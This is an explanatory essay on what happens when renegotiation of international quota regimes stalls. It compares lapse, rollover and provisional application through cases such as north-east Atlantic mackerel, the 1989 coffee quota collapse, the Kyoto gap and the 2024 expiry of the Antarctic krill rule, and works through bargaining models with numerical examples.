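# Default rules when renegotiation of an international quota regime stalls

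## What is a default rule, and why do quota talks run past their deadlines?

A quota regime is an international agreement that limits a total and divides it among states for a set period. Governments have used such regimes for fish catches, coffee exports, greenhouse gas emissions and nuclear warheads. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, also assigns each member a quota, which determines what the member pays in and most of its voting power. A limit on the computing power used to train AI models would be another case, if states agreed on one.

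These regimes usually run for a few years at a time, and then the members have to negotiate the next period. The talks often miss the deadline. The default rule determines what applies when a period has ended and no new agreement is in force. It also matters before the deadline, because each government compares the deal on offer with its reversion point, which is what it would end up with if talks failed.

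### One regime, three layers

North-east Atlantic mackerel swim through the waters of six coastal parties: the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. A scientific body, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, advises each year on how much the fleets can catch. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets out a deal that four of the six made in December 2025, with a total catch of 299,010 tonnes for 2026. After bilateral transfers, the UK's share was 30.55% (about 91,300 tonnes), Norway's 26.40%, the Faroe Islands' 12.00% and Iceland's 10.50% (about 31,400 tonnes). A state can carry up to 10% of its quota into the next year if it doesn't use it, and one that overshoots by up to 10% loses the same amount from its next quota.

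This regime has three layers. The cap is the overall limit (299,010 tonnes), and the shares are each state's part of it. Monitoring is the reporting and inspection used to check whether states comply. For mackerel, this means exchanging catch figures and controlling vessels at sea and in port.

Each layer can survive or end without the others. The four states' percentages run through 2028, while the tonnage needs a fresh decision every year, so the shares can outlive the cap. The reverse happened in October 2024, when all six coastal parties agreed on 576,958 tonnes for 2025 but not on how to divide it, according to the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*. Each party set its own quota and agreed to tell the others the figure. They kept exchanging catch data. For 2027 the six again agreed on a total, 352,900 tonnes, and put off the shares, according to Fishnews' *По атлантической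 скумбрии назначили общую квоту*, a report in the Russian trade press.

A cap without shares tends to be exceeded, since nothing makes the separate quotas add up to it. World Fishing reported that even with the four-party deal, the coastal states' fishing for 2026 would be around 107.5% of the cap, compared with almost 118%.

Monitoring can also outlast both other layers. In *Legal considerations relating to a possible gap* (UNFCCC, 2010), the UN climate secretariat examined what would happen if the emission limits of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, expired before new ones took effect. It concluded that industrialised countries would have no limits under the Protocol in the meantime but would still have to prepare emission inventories under the parent climate convention. Some of the Protocol's stricter reporting duties would become doubtful, because they were meant to check the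 expired limits.

### Why the periods are fixed

States could avoid renewal talks by dividing the total permanently, but they mostly don't because they cannot foresee what a share will be worth to them in ten or twenty years. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) tested this idea on a random sample of agreements and found that states choose fixed durations more often as uncertainty grows.

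The 1962 International Coffee Agreement gave each exporting country a quota to keep coffee prices up. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that the fight over shares would have been intractable without an end date. With one, every exporter could accept the 1962 division for a few years. Members then changed the division in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one. Koremenos was responding to the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, who had taken the longer survival of treaties as a sign of deeper commitment. She argues for measuring how long cooperation lasts instead, since it can last a long time through a series of short agreements.

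The price is that every renewal reopens the division.

### Why the talks overrun

Under a given cap, shares are zero-sum. The four mackerel shares of December 2025 add up to 79.45%, which leaves 20.55%, or about 61,400 tonnes, for everybody else. An extra percentage point for the EU has to come out of someone else's catch. The parties may all prefer a deal to no deal but rank the possible deals in opposite orders, which Fearon (1998) calls a bargaining problem in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. The bargaining plays out over time, as each side makes offers or holds out for concessions. Neither knows the other's true minimum, so both can bluff.

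Fearon's main point is that the longer states expect a regime to last, the harder they should fight over its terms. In his model, states first bargain over which deal to adopt, then enforce it in a repeated game where each is tempted to cheat. A long future helps enforcement, as scholars of cooperation had already argued, because cheating today invites retaliation tomorrow. But it also makes agreement harder to reach, because a good share is worth more the longer it lasts, which gives states more reason to hold out for one. This is a theoretical result, which Fearon supports with a short discussion of the early Cold War arms competition, and it gives a reason to expect delay without measuring how much. It fits the coffee case, where a limited period lowered the stakes enough for a deal. Limiting the period probably helps less where negotiators treat the old shares as the starting point for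 the new ones, since a state that makes a concession then loses something in every later period too.

When capacity shifts, at least one party comes to see the old division as wrong. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, an article in the Harvard International Law Journal, argues that a state which expects to become more powerful gives something up when it accepts terms that make leaving costly. Rising states therefore have reason to avoid such terms, while declining states want them, as Brazil did. For mackerel, climate change is shifting fish stocks between national waters, which complicates the quota talks, according to Fishnews' *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди*, and the parties have had no agreed shares for more than ten years.

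Waiting can also benefit a party. While no shares are agreed, each mackerel party fishes the quota it has set for itself, so a government whose quota is higher than any share it could win in negotiations has little reason to hurry. The timing of the talks is consistent with this. In October 2024 the six parties promised to discuss shares again by that December. A year later four of them reached the partial deal, and the EU, with no agreed total, set a provisional quota alone (European Commission, 2025). Talks in March 2026 ended without agreement. The Brussels Times' *North Atlantic mackerel talks stall as overfishing fears clash with diplomacy* reported that the Commission complained afterwards that several parties had promised flexibility and shown none, though the EU was chairing those talks and had its own share at stake.

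Even after diplomats reach a deal, parliaments often have to approve it. An amendment to the Kyoto Protocol takes effect on the ninetieth day after three quarters of the parties have accepted it. In 2010 the Protocol had 190 parties, so the secretariat calculated that 143 of them had to accept an amendment by 3 October 2012 for new limits to start on 1 January 2013. Adopting the amendment at the 2010 session would have given national legislatures less than two years to approve it, and adopting it in 2011 would have given them less than one.

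### Two kinds of stall

A regime can stall because the parties have not agreed on a new text (a bargaining deadlock), or because they have agreed on one but too few states have formally accepted it for it to take effect (a ratification gap).

New START, the treaty that capped the deployed strategic nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, ended in a bargaining deadlock. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The Kyoto Protocol had a ratification gap because its parties adopted limits for a second period in December 2012, weeks before the first period ended. The IMF also had a ratification gap. Its members approved a new division of quotas in 2010, then waited about five years for the United States to accept it.

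The available remedies depend on whether the talks are in a ratification gap or a deadlock. In a ratification gap, governments have agreed on the numbers but still lack consent at home, sometimes because of a single holdout, a party whose missing consent blocks a change that the others accept. Governments can start using the new text before it is ratified if their own laws allow it. In a deadlock there is no new text, so the only options are the old limits or none. The distinction is not always clear, because a legislature that withholds approval to get better terms has in effect reopened the bargaining.

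### The four defaults and who chooses them

| Default rule | What applies after the period ends | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | The limits end on the expiry date and nothing replaces them | An end date, with no provision for what follows |
| Rollover | The last period's cap and shares stay in force until the parties change them | A clause in the treaty, or a later agreement among the parties |
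| Provisional application | States apply an agreed new text before it has formally entered into force | A finished text and the consent of each state that applies it |
| Informal adherence | States keep to expired or unratified limits by political choice, without legal duty | A decision by each government, which it can reverse |

The default rule depends first on the treaty text. The general law is in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (official UK text published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO 1980). Under Article 54, a treaty ends as its own terms provide, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 70, once a treaty has ended, the parties owe no further performance unless the treaty provides otherwise or they agree otherwise, but rights and obligations that have already arisen under it remain. Neither article extends a quota past its end date. If the drafters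 set an end date and no rule for what follows, the default is that the quota lapses, whether or not they chose that deliberately.

Quotas can lapse while the treaty that contains them stays in force. The Kyoto Protocol has no end date, and only its emission limits are set for fixed periods, so some of its institutions and duties could continue through a gap between periods.

Drafters who want an arrangement to roll over have to say so in the text. The four mackerel parties did. Their arrangements apply through 2028 and continue afterwards unless one party gives at least 12 months' notice of withdrawal or all four decide on something else. The wording is soft (the delegations "indicated they would continue"), so the rollover is closer to a statement of intent than to a treaty obligation.

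The regular meeting of a treaty's members can choose the default only to the extent that the treaty allows. Members of the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can adjust its limits by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone. Kyoto's meeting of the parties had no such power over its emission limits. The climate secretariat advised that the meeting could vote to extend the first period, but only as a political commitment without legal force. A binding extension would have needed an amendment, which would have faced the same slow ratification as the new limits.

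A treaty can apply provisionally only if its text or a separate agreement among the negotiating states allows it, and each state must still consent. Informal adherence is the only default a state can adopt alone. Russia adopted this default when New START expired, saying it would respect the treaty's central limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

### Four tests

A cap holds only if the states' actual total stays within it. A default can keep a limit legally in force while the states together exceed it, as the fishing fleets have done. According to the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, catches of mackerel, herring and blue whiting in the north-east Atlantic exceeded scientific advice by a total of about 7.5 million tonnes over the past decade.

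If monitoring continues after the deadline, states can tell a small overshoot from a large one and respond in proportion. Without it, each has to guess, and a cautious government will guess high. Monitoring is also slow to rebuild, because inspectors leave and governments fall out of the habit of reporting.

The third test is whether the parties still have a reason to agree. If a default suits one party better than any likely deal, that party can hold out indefinitely. This test can conflict with the first, since a default that keeps the total under the cap may also remove the urgency of reaching a deal.

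A dissatisfied state can abandon its quota without leaving the regime, so counting only formal withdrawals will miss such cases. For 2026, Russia, which fishes mackerel but is not one of the six coastal parties, raised its own quota to 67,548 tonnes, more than the total left over by the four-party deal. The other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, the regional body to which Russia also belongs, responded by limiting Russian catches in international waters to 1,495 tonnes. The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters* reported that the EU, the UK and Iceland agreed to close their ports to Russian vessels carrying mackerel above that limit. Russia objected and remained a member of the Commission.

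## How does the default rule change the bargaining?

A government will normally refuse a quota that leaves it worse off than no deal would. Its reversion point, the outcome it gets without a deal, therefore sets the minimum it will accept. Changing the default rule changes that minimum for every party, as well as their combined loss if the talks fail.

### Voters and school budgets

Many American school districts put their budgets to a local vote. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models such a vote. An official who wants the largest possible budget and knows exactly what each voter prefers makes one proposal, which the voters can only accept or refuse. If they refuse, a legal rule sets the budget, perhaps at zero or at last year's level. The 1978 article uses the term "fall-back position" for this outcome, and its successor,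 *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), uses "reversion point".

The official's power depends on how bad the reversion point is. Voters who would otherwise have no school budget will approve a much larger one than they want. Romer and Rosenthal also imagine a highway department that asks voters to pay to replace an old bridge. Cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the state of the old one, provided it was worth building at all, but in the model, the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can get voters to spend. If the reversion point already gives the median voter as much as he wants, no larger budget can pass and the reversion point stands.

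A later change to Oregon's rule tested the theory. Without voter approval, its districts could spend only a statutory amount, which was based on their 1916 spending and was zero in many places. From 1987 to 1990, a district that lost the vote kept at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for a large budget by threatening a low one. Two of the three researchers were testing their own theory, but the change is a close domestic parallel to replacing lapse with rollover.

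Quota talks differ from these votes because every party can make offers. The reversion point still matters when the parties share the gains from a deal, as a small example shows.

### Two states and a cap of 100

Suppose states A and B share a cap of 100, with 60 for A and 40 for B, and each unit of quota is worth one point. If the limits lapse when the period ends, both states race to take as much as they can, and after the costs of the race, A has 30 points and B has 20. A new deal would be worth 100 in total, 50 more than the race. If the states split that gain equally, each gets 25 more than it would from the race, and the new shares are 55 and 45.

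Under a rollover, the shares stay at 60 and 40 if talks fail. These already add up to 100, so a deal would leave nothing extra to divide. A has no reason to accept less than 60, and the old shares continue.

Some treaties let the old quotas continue at a reduced level when renegotiation stalls. If they continue at 90 per cent, A falls back on 54 and B on 36. A deal recovers the missing 10 points, which the states split equally, so A gets 59 and B gets 41.

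| If the talks fail | Reversion point (A, B) | Deal if they split the gain equally | Deal if A makes the only offer | Deal if B makes the only offer | Joint loss if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | 30, 20 | 55/45 | 80/20 | 30/70 | 50 |
| Rollover | 60, 40 | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 | 0 |
| Rollover at 90 per cent | 54, 36 | 59/41 | 64/36 | 54/46 | 10 |

If the parties split the gains from agreement equally, A's share is 50 plus half the difference between the two reversion points. That difference is 10 under lapse, 20 under rollover and 18 under the reduced rollover. Compared with rollover, lapse moves five points from A to B because in the race A would lose 30 points of its old quota's value and B only 20. A default can therefore favour one party even if nobody designed it to, and the size of the joint loss doesn't show which party that is. Halving both quotas would also give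 reversion points of 30 and 20, and so the same deal as under lapse.

The two single-offer columns use Romer and Rosenthal's assumption that one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Under lapse, A could take 80 by offering B the 20 it would get without a deal, while B could hold A to 30 if it made the offer. A's share thus varies by 50 points depending on who proposes, which equals the amount the race would destroy. With the reduced rollover, it varies by 10. A harsh default therefore makes it more valuable to control the procedure, for example by chairing the talks or drafting the only text under negotiation.

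How often talks fail also matters. If they fail a quarter of the time under the reduced rollover, the expected loss is 2.5 points. Lapse loses 50 points, so it would have a smaller expected loss only if talks failed less than 5 per cent of the time. A threat of that size might reduce failures that much, but the example cannot show whether it would, because nothing in it causes talks to fail.

Rollover can also waste more than the table suggests. Suppose the states are dividing a fish catch, and the stock recovers enough to support a cap of 120. The old quotas still add up to 100, so failing to agree wastes 20 points. Splitting those points equally would give the states 70 and 50. The loss from a rollover starts at zero and grows as the old cap goes out of date.

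### Why talks fail when both sides would gain

If both states know all these numbers and can divide the total however they like, standard bargaining theory predicts that they will agree at once. Delay arises in Fearon's model because he allows only two deals, each better for one of the states. They can't start cooperating until one concedes, and they lose something each day they wait. He justifies this limit partly by domestic politics, since having to rebuild a consensus among agencies and interest groups can make it very hard for a leader to make a new offer.

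In his notation the deals are points x and y on a scale from 0 to 1, with x larger. State 1 gets the value of the point each year, and state 2 gets one minus that value. Waiting costs the states c₁ and c₂ a year, and both discount the future at a rate r. In any equilibrium where they don't settle immediately, the expected wait is

$$\frac{x-y}{r\,[\,1+c_1+c_2-(x-y)\,]}$$

The wait grows with the distance between the deals and shrinks as the costs of deadlock rise. Fearon's example sets x at 1, y at 0, both costs at 5 and the discount rate at 10 per cent. The expected wait is then one year, and the states settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time. These figures are for the slowest equilibrium. In other equilibria, one state may give in at the start.

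A default rule changes how much each of the two states loses per year of deadlock. Fearon's formula uses the losses from not cooperating at all, so applying it to a rollover stretches it somewhat, but the direction of the effect is clear. If a milder default cut each state's annual loss from 5 points to 0.5, the expected wait would rise from one year to ten, and the chance of settling within a year would fall to about 10 per cent. A soft default therefore makes each year of deadlock less harmful but prolongs the deadlock, so the total loss may not fall at all. In this illustration it is 10 points either way, since the two states together lose 10 a year for one year or 1 a year for ten.

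Uncertainty adds to the delay. In a second version of the model, each state knows how much it loses from deadlock but not how much the other loses. States that lose less hold out longer and are more likely to get the deal they prefer, so a state proves that it can withstand deadlock by holding out. If the default keeps these losses small for every state, proving this takes longer.

The result assumes that few deals are possible. Fearon says that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when states can propose any division. As the losses from waiting shrink, some models predict immediate agreement, while others predict a delay that grows without limit. A cap is easy to divide finely, which should reduce the problem, but negotiators who defend a round number or a historical share behave as if only two deals existed.

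World trade talks offer some evidence that a deadline produces concessions only if missing it has real consequences. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the US executive's authority to negotiate expired. In the Uruguay Round, that authority expired in December 1990 with no agreement. The Bush administration won an extension to June 1993, but that date also passed without an agreement. Fearon suggests that the 1990 deadline was less credible because the law already allowed for an extension. He writes that deadlines the negotiators set for themselves were largely useless for eliciting final offers. The lapse of a quota regime would probably exert as little pressure if everyone expected the parties to postpone it.

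Even a credible prospect of lapse will not lead a state to make concessions if it expects to win the race that follows. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not indefinitely sustain its effort to match American arms output, and concluded that the United States should not give up this advantage without getting much in return. He saw the cost of the race as a reason to wait because he expected it to strain the Soviet Union first.

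Rollover also raises the stakes of the original division. At a 10 per cent discount rate, an extra point of quota is worth about 3.9 points today if a state keeps it for five years, and 10 if it keeps it forever. If the parties know that the agreed shares will continue until all of them consent to a change, they are bargaining over a value closer to 10, even if the treaty says five years. The benefit that Koremenos credits to the coffee agreement's end date depends on the shares actually ending.

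### When each deal becomes the next reversion point

Under a rollover, today's agreement stays in force if the next round of talks fails. Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, a draft of an article published in 2016, studied how this affects two players who bargain repeatedly. In each period they choose between two policies, and the existing one stays unless both vote to change it. Circumstances and preferences change over time, but one player always favours one of the policies more than the other player does. The paper is mainly about legislatures, but it lists treaties such as those of the World Trade Organization among its applications.

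In one numerical example, two players choose between two policies, such as a high cap and a low cap. On average both prefer the same one, say the low cap, but one prefers it strongly and the other only slightly. Their actual preferences conflict in 34 per cent of periods, but they vote for different caps in 77 per cent.

The existing policy matters only in years when the players disagree, and in those years the player less keen on the low cap always wants the high one. If it agrees to the low cap in a year when that suits both, the other can later veto a return to the high cap. So it often refuses, even when the low cap would be better for it that year. The keener player has the same worry in reverse and refuses to leave the low cap. Each expects more refusals from the other, which makes it more important to have its preferred policy in place, so both refuse even more often.

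When players are patient and sufficiently divided, the policy stops responding to circumstances altogether. The published version, *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016), shows that even players with almost identical preferences can deadlock if they are patient enough. Patience helps states enforce a deal, but here it makes agreement harder, as it does in Fearon's model.

The problem gets worse as more players have to consent. More of them can block a change, and each blocker also defends the existing policy more stubbornly because it expects to be stuck with it. Under simple majority rule in the model, one player's vote is always decisive, and the distortion disappears. Quota regimes are usually far from simple majority rule, since they need the consent of every state or of a large majority.

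The draft suggests that a cap designed to be easy to tighten and hard to loosen may rarely be tightened. It models three voters under a rule that lets any two move to one policy but requires all three to agree to move back. Suppose the easy move is to the low cap. Under plain majority rule, the high cap would be in force 69 per cent of the time. The one-way rule would reduce this to 55 per cent if voters considered only the present. But voters who look ahead know they could hardly ever undo a move to the low cap, so they almost never make it, and the high cap is in force 99.96 per cent of the time. These figures come from one choice of preferences, and others would give a weaker effect. The mechanism seems likely to carry over to treaties, where governments often worry about being unable to reverse a concession.

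Dziuda and Loeper recommend a fixed reversion point, one that does not change with the latest agreement. In their model, this makes players vote according to their preferences again, because a vote today cannot worsen the voter's position later. They therefore support sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If the same kinds of shock keep recurring, they say, the reversion point may have to follow some outside measure, as pensions in some countries follow inflation or life expectancy. They concede that players may disagree about which fixed point to choose.

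Romer and Rosenthal had taken nearly the opposite view of sunset laws in 1978, when Congress was considering a bill requiring federal programmes to be reauthorised at least every five years. They argued that the threat of a zero budget could help agencies extract more money for programmes that most legislators wanted to keep. They thought an ordinary non-zero reversion point would control spending better.

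The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when talks fail. Romer and Rosenthal let one side make all the proposals and allow a refusal to be disastrous. Dziuda and Loeper give both sides a veto and always set the fixed reversion point at one of the two normal policies, so disagreement never causes a collapse. Their argument for sunset clauses therefore applies to a quota regime only if the period after expiry is tolerable. When a lapse starts a race that destroys half the value of the cap, Romer and Rosenthal's worry seems more realistic, at least if one state controls the text.

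The theory of public budgets offers a defence of rollover. Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, compare mandatory spending, which continues until the parties change it, with discretionary spending, which stops if they fail to agree. These correspond to rollover and lapse. In a model where two parties split a fixed budget each period between a public good and transfers to their own side, mandatory programmes lead to more spending on the public good. Both parties can also expect to be better off under mandatory programmes if they are patient, they value the good to a similar degree and power changes hands often. A plausible reason is that a party that may soon lose power wants the other party to be constrained as well.

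States in a quota regime are probably patient enough for mutual insurance to work, but they rarely take turns at being the stronger side. When capacity moves steadily towards one state, a rollover protects only the other, so mutual insurance is a weak argument for it.

### Investment before the next round

The default also affects what states do between negotiations. Suppose B can spend 7 points on a technology that lets it produce the same output with 10 fewer units of quota. This raises the value of a deal from 100 to 110, so the investment is worth making for the two states together. But if the quotas are about to lapse, B's reversion point stays at 20, because the saving is worth nothing in a race where no quota limits anybody. If the states split the gains from a deal equally, B ends up with 50, which is 5 more than before, and A takes the other 5 by bargaining B's quota down. B would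 spend 7 to gain 5, so it will not invest. Under a rollover, B would keep its full quota and all 10 points.

In *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements*, Harstad models countries that both pollute and invest in technology, under agreements that can limit emissions but not investment. Countries do badly without an agreement and even worse with short-term ones. If they expect to negotiate again soon, they invest less in technology, because a country that can cut emissions cheaply will have to accept deeper cuts. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Harstad concludes that a long-term agreement should set tighter limits if it is relatively short-lived, to encourage investment, and should last longer when countries benefit more from each other's technology.

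In the same model, renegotiation leads to the best achievable outcome if countries can renegotiate an agreement that is still in force. The likely reason is that the reversion point is different. If talks to reopen a strict agreement fail, a country falls back on strict limits, which its technology helps it meet. After a lapse there are no limits to meet, so the technology does little to strengthen its bargaining position. On this view, short agreements do less damage when they roll over, especially if the limits that continue are tight.

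The conclusion is theoretical and depends on the assumption that states cannot contract on investment. A regime that could verify and reward investment directly would avoid much of the problem.

### No enforcer, and an open exit

Courts will hold an Oregon school district to the result of a budget vote, but no court can hold a state to a quota in the same way. Deals between states depend instead on the threat of retaliation. In Fearon's model, good monitoring strengthens that threat by shortening the time a state can cheat undetected. Lopsided deals between equally powerful states are harder to sustain because the state with the smaller share is more tempted to break them.

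Default rules, like new deals, limit a state only while it prefers them to leaving. Under a rollover, the state compares its old quota with what it could get by leaving.

Suppose that B, in the earlier example, has grown, so that a race would now leave A with 24 and B with 38. Under a full rollover B gets 40, so it stays and the shares remain 60 and 40, whereas bargaining under a lapse rule would now give A 43 and B 57. With the rollover at 90 per cent, B would get 36, less than it can expect from the race. It can then credibly threaten to quit, so the race becomes the real reversion point. The 10 per cent cut now shifts 17 points to B, compared with one when B was weaker. If the talks fail, A and B together lose 38 points, rather than the 10 the designers meant to put at risk.

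The strongest outside option among the parties limits how far a reduced rollover can cut quotas. A cut that pushes a satisfied state to negotiate may cause a dissatisfied one to leave the regime. Designers would need to know roughly what each state could get alone, and states have more reason to exaggerate that figure than any other.

A state can also leave before the deadline. Fearon distinguishes talks over new gains from cases where a state threatens to end existing cooperation unless it gets better terms, such as the trade disputes in which the United States threatened tariffs. A default rule does little against a state that is ready to provoke a crisis in the second year of a five-year deal.

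A lapse also puts less pressure on states to reach a deal when there is no enforcer. In Fearon's model, states that expect to be unable to monitor or enforce any new agreement have no reason to bargain seriously, however costly the race. They may hold talks for show or sign something vague. If a lapse ends inspections as well as the old limits, it could therefore remove the conditions for a new deal.

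## What happens when quotas end and nothing replaces them?

A lapse can remove a whole quota regime or only part of it. In July 1989, after renewal talks failed, the members of the International Coffee Agreement suspended all their export quotas, and coffee prices fell sharply. In 2024 the states that manage fishing around Antarctica let one of their two main krill rules expire. The expired rule had spread the catch over different waters, and the one that remained limited the total. The krill fleets crowded into one area, took more than twice the old limit there, and stopped when they reached the total limit.

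### Coffee in 1989

In the years between 1963 and 1989 when export quotas were in force, the coffee agreement set an annual limit for each exporting member. As Coggins explains, the quota covered only shipments to importing members, so exporters could sell their surplus to countries outside the agreement, often at low prices. An importing member such as the United States could therefore pay more for its coffee than a buyer that had never joined.

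By 1989 the coffee agreement had 74 members and regulated 90% of world coffee trade, and sales outside it had become the main dispute. Brazil, the largest producer, and the United States, the largest consumer, had failed to settle the dispute in more than a year of talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talks Try to Save Coffee Prices Pact*.

The quarrel was also over shares. A country that grows far more than its quota has the most to sell outside it, and the obvious remedy is to raise its quota and cut another exporter's. Brazil, whose share of world production was declining, had the most quota to lose. Global Coffee Report's *Information central* reports that in the 1980s millions of consumers were discovering smooth arabica coffees, while many traders and roasters complained that the quotas held the industry back. In July 1989 Bernhard Rothfos, a large German trading firm, said the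 agreement had "failed because it was unable to adapt to changing market conditions". The firm had its own reasons to welcome a free market, but its complaint is plausible, since shares fixed country by country can follow demand only if some exporter accepts a cut.

The last coffee quota talks failed at the beginning of July 1989. *International Coffee Organization Export Quota System Collapses; Prices Plummet* (Neagle, 1989) reported the result on 4 July.

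The members' previous suspension followed a rule in the agreement, which required them to lift quotas once the average price had stayed above $1.5008 a pound for 45 days. The Los Angeles Times' *ICO Moves to Halt Soaring Prices* (1986) reported this rule and an average price of about $1.80 in February 1986. That suspension was brief and came when exporters were earning plenty without quotas. In 1989 the members lifted quotas when exporters needed them, and they had no agreed terms for bringing them back.

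After coffee export quotas ended in 1989, exporters could ship as much as they liked. Prices dropped significantly and in 1992 reached their lowest level in twenty years, according to *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* (Foli, 2015). The fall hurt producing countries, many of them heavily in debt, while importers paid less. Coffee trees take years to mature and then keep bearing, so growers could not quickly cut output to match the lower price. By 1994 the makers of cheap canned coffee were raising their retail prices to avoid losses, and the Los Angeles Times (1994) traced the market's volatility to the 1989 breakup of the quota system.

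The lapse probably explains only part of this. Foli also concludes that none of the four coffee agreements kept prices stable for long. The quotas existed to hold prices up, so removing them was bound to lower prices somewhat. That fall hurt exporters but benefited coffee drinkers, which matters when judging how much pressure the threat of a lapse put on importing countries.

The International Coffee Organization, which ran the quotas, continued after they ended. Its members have not restored them, and it now presents itself as a source of solutions for the industry.

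### Krill from 2024

Krill are small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages the krill fishery. It has 27 members and decides by consensus, so one objection can block a measure. Nearly all the fishing takes place in the Atlantic part of the Southern Ocean, which CCAMLR calls Area 48. The two main krill rules cover four of its subareas, 48.1 to 48.4.

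CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024) limits the krill catch in the southwest Atlantic sector of the Southern Ocean to 5.61 million tonnes a season. Until the members divide that amount among smaller management units, however, fleets must stop at a "trigger level" of 620,000 tonnes. This level, which dates from 1991, is the sum of the largest catches ever taken in each subarea up to that time, and has no direct link to the size of the krill stock. The measure has no end date.

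In 2009, members adopted Measure 51-07, which spread the 620,000 tonnes over the four subareas to protect predators, especially those that breed on land, from heavy fishing near their colonies. The maximum shares were 25%, 45%, 45% and 15%. These add up to 130%, which left the fleets some freedom to follow the krill. The shares were assigned to subareas rather than states, and vessels from all members compete for the same tonnes, so the krill fishery shows only part of what happens when a quota regime loses its shares.

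CCAMLR first set Measure 51-07 to expire with the 2010/11 season, then extended it to 2014, 2016 and 2021, and after that one year at a time.

In 2024 CCAMLR members tried to replace measure 51-07 with a broader package. The fishing states wanted higher catches, and many others wanted a marine protected area off the Antarctic Peninsula. *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024) reports that many delegates left a symposium in South Korea that July believing they had a deal. According to CCAMLR's preliminary report of its October meeting, the package would have extended 51-07 for one more year and then started a three-year trial with higher catch limits, on condition that members also agreed on the protected area.

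China argued that higher limits did not need to depend on a protected area. Russia rejected the link altogether, and some members feared that a combined measure would protect the area for too short a time. When the package failed, the chair proposed extending 51-07 by itself for a year. Most members were willing, but without consensus the measure expired at the end of the season.

Accounts of who blocked the extension differ. Bloom and colleagues name China and Russia, while Australia and the United States later referred to one member without naming it. Rodolfo Werner, a conservation campaigner quoted in Mongabay's *More krill fishing and no new protected areas for Antarctic seas* (2024), suggested that China blocked it after others insisted on lower catch limits. China replied that nobody had requested the expiry and that it followed from the text. Because the limit lapsed automatically,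 a government could end it without proposing to do so.

China had an evident reason to prefer new terms. In 2022, CCAMLR's scientists advised a catch limit of 668,101 tonnes for Subarea 48.1 alone, more than four times what Conservation Measure 51-07 allowed there. Many members accepted the figure as sound science but disagreed on how to apply it.

The next season was the first without the division. The catches below come from CCAMLR's fishery report, and the old limits are the percentages in Conservation Measure 51-07 multiplied by 620,000 tonnes.

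| Subarea | Old limit (tonnes) | Catch 2023/24 | Catch 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.1, Antarctic Peninsula | 155,000 | 164,641 | 359,266 |
| 48.2, South Orkney Islands | 279,000 | 176,789 | 260,630 |
| 48.3, South Georgia | 279,000 | 156,920 | 5,022 |
| 48.4, South Sandwich Islands | 93,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All four subareas | 620,000 | 498,350 | 624,918 |

In the twelve seasons before 2024/25, the catch in Subarea 48.1 stayed between about 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes. That season it more than doubled. Norwegian vessels took 171,003 tonnes and Chinese vessels 160,344, so each fleet alone exceeded the old limit for all fleets combined. Judging by the monthly figures, 51-07 would have closed the subarea in May.

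CCAMLR's Scientific Committee concluded that catches this high in Subarea 48.1 could not have occurred under Conservation Measure 51-07, but added that sea ice and krill movement may have affected where vessels fished. An industry representative quoted in Inside Climate News' *Record Krill Catch Prompts Early End to Fishing Season in Antarctica* pointed to growing fishing capacity and the ability to fish in winter. Both probably mattered, and the lack of an area limit matters more when the fleet is larger.

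The ecological harm is harder to establish. Most members considered the concentrated fishing unsafe, while China maintained that there was no evidence of damage. Penguins can't travel as far from their colonies while they breed, roughly from November to March. The fleets took about 51,000 tonnes in Subarea 48.1 from December to March, 14% of the season's catch there, and most of the rest between May and July. This timing reduces the concern about breeding penguins, but the effect on whales, seals and the krill themselves remains uncertain.

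Voluntary restraint did little. At the 2025 meeting, some members recalled that the krill companies' association, ARK, had promised to keep to the old division but had not done so. Chile reported that its own fleet left the subarea once the catch reached 155,000 tonnes, but Chilean vessels took only 4,225 tonnes there all season.

The total catch, by contrast, stayed close to its limit. CCAMLR closed the fishery on 1 August 2025, four months early and for the first time. The final catch exceeded the trigger level by 4,917 tonnes, or 0.8%, about a day and a half of fishing at July's pace. Vessels report their catches for every five-day period within two days of its end, so the secretariat can tell when the total is nearing the limit. This reporting did not depend on measure 51-07 and continued after the measure expired.

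### Two more meetings without a deal

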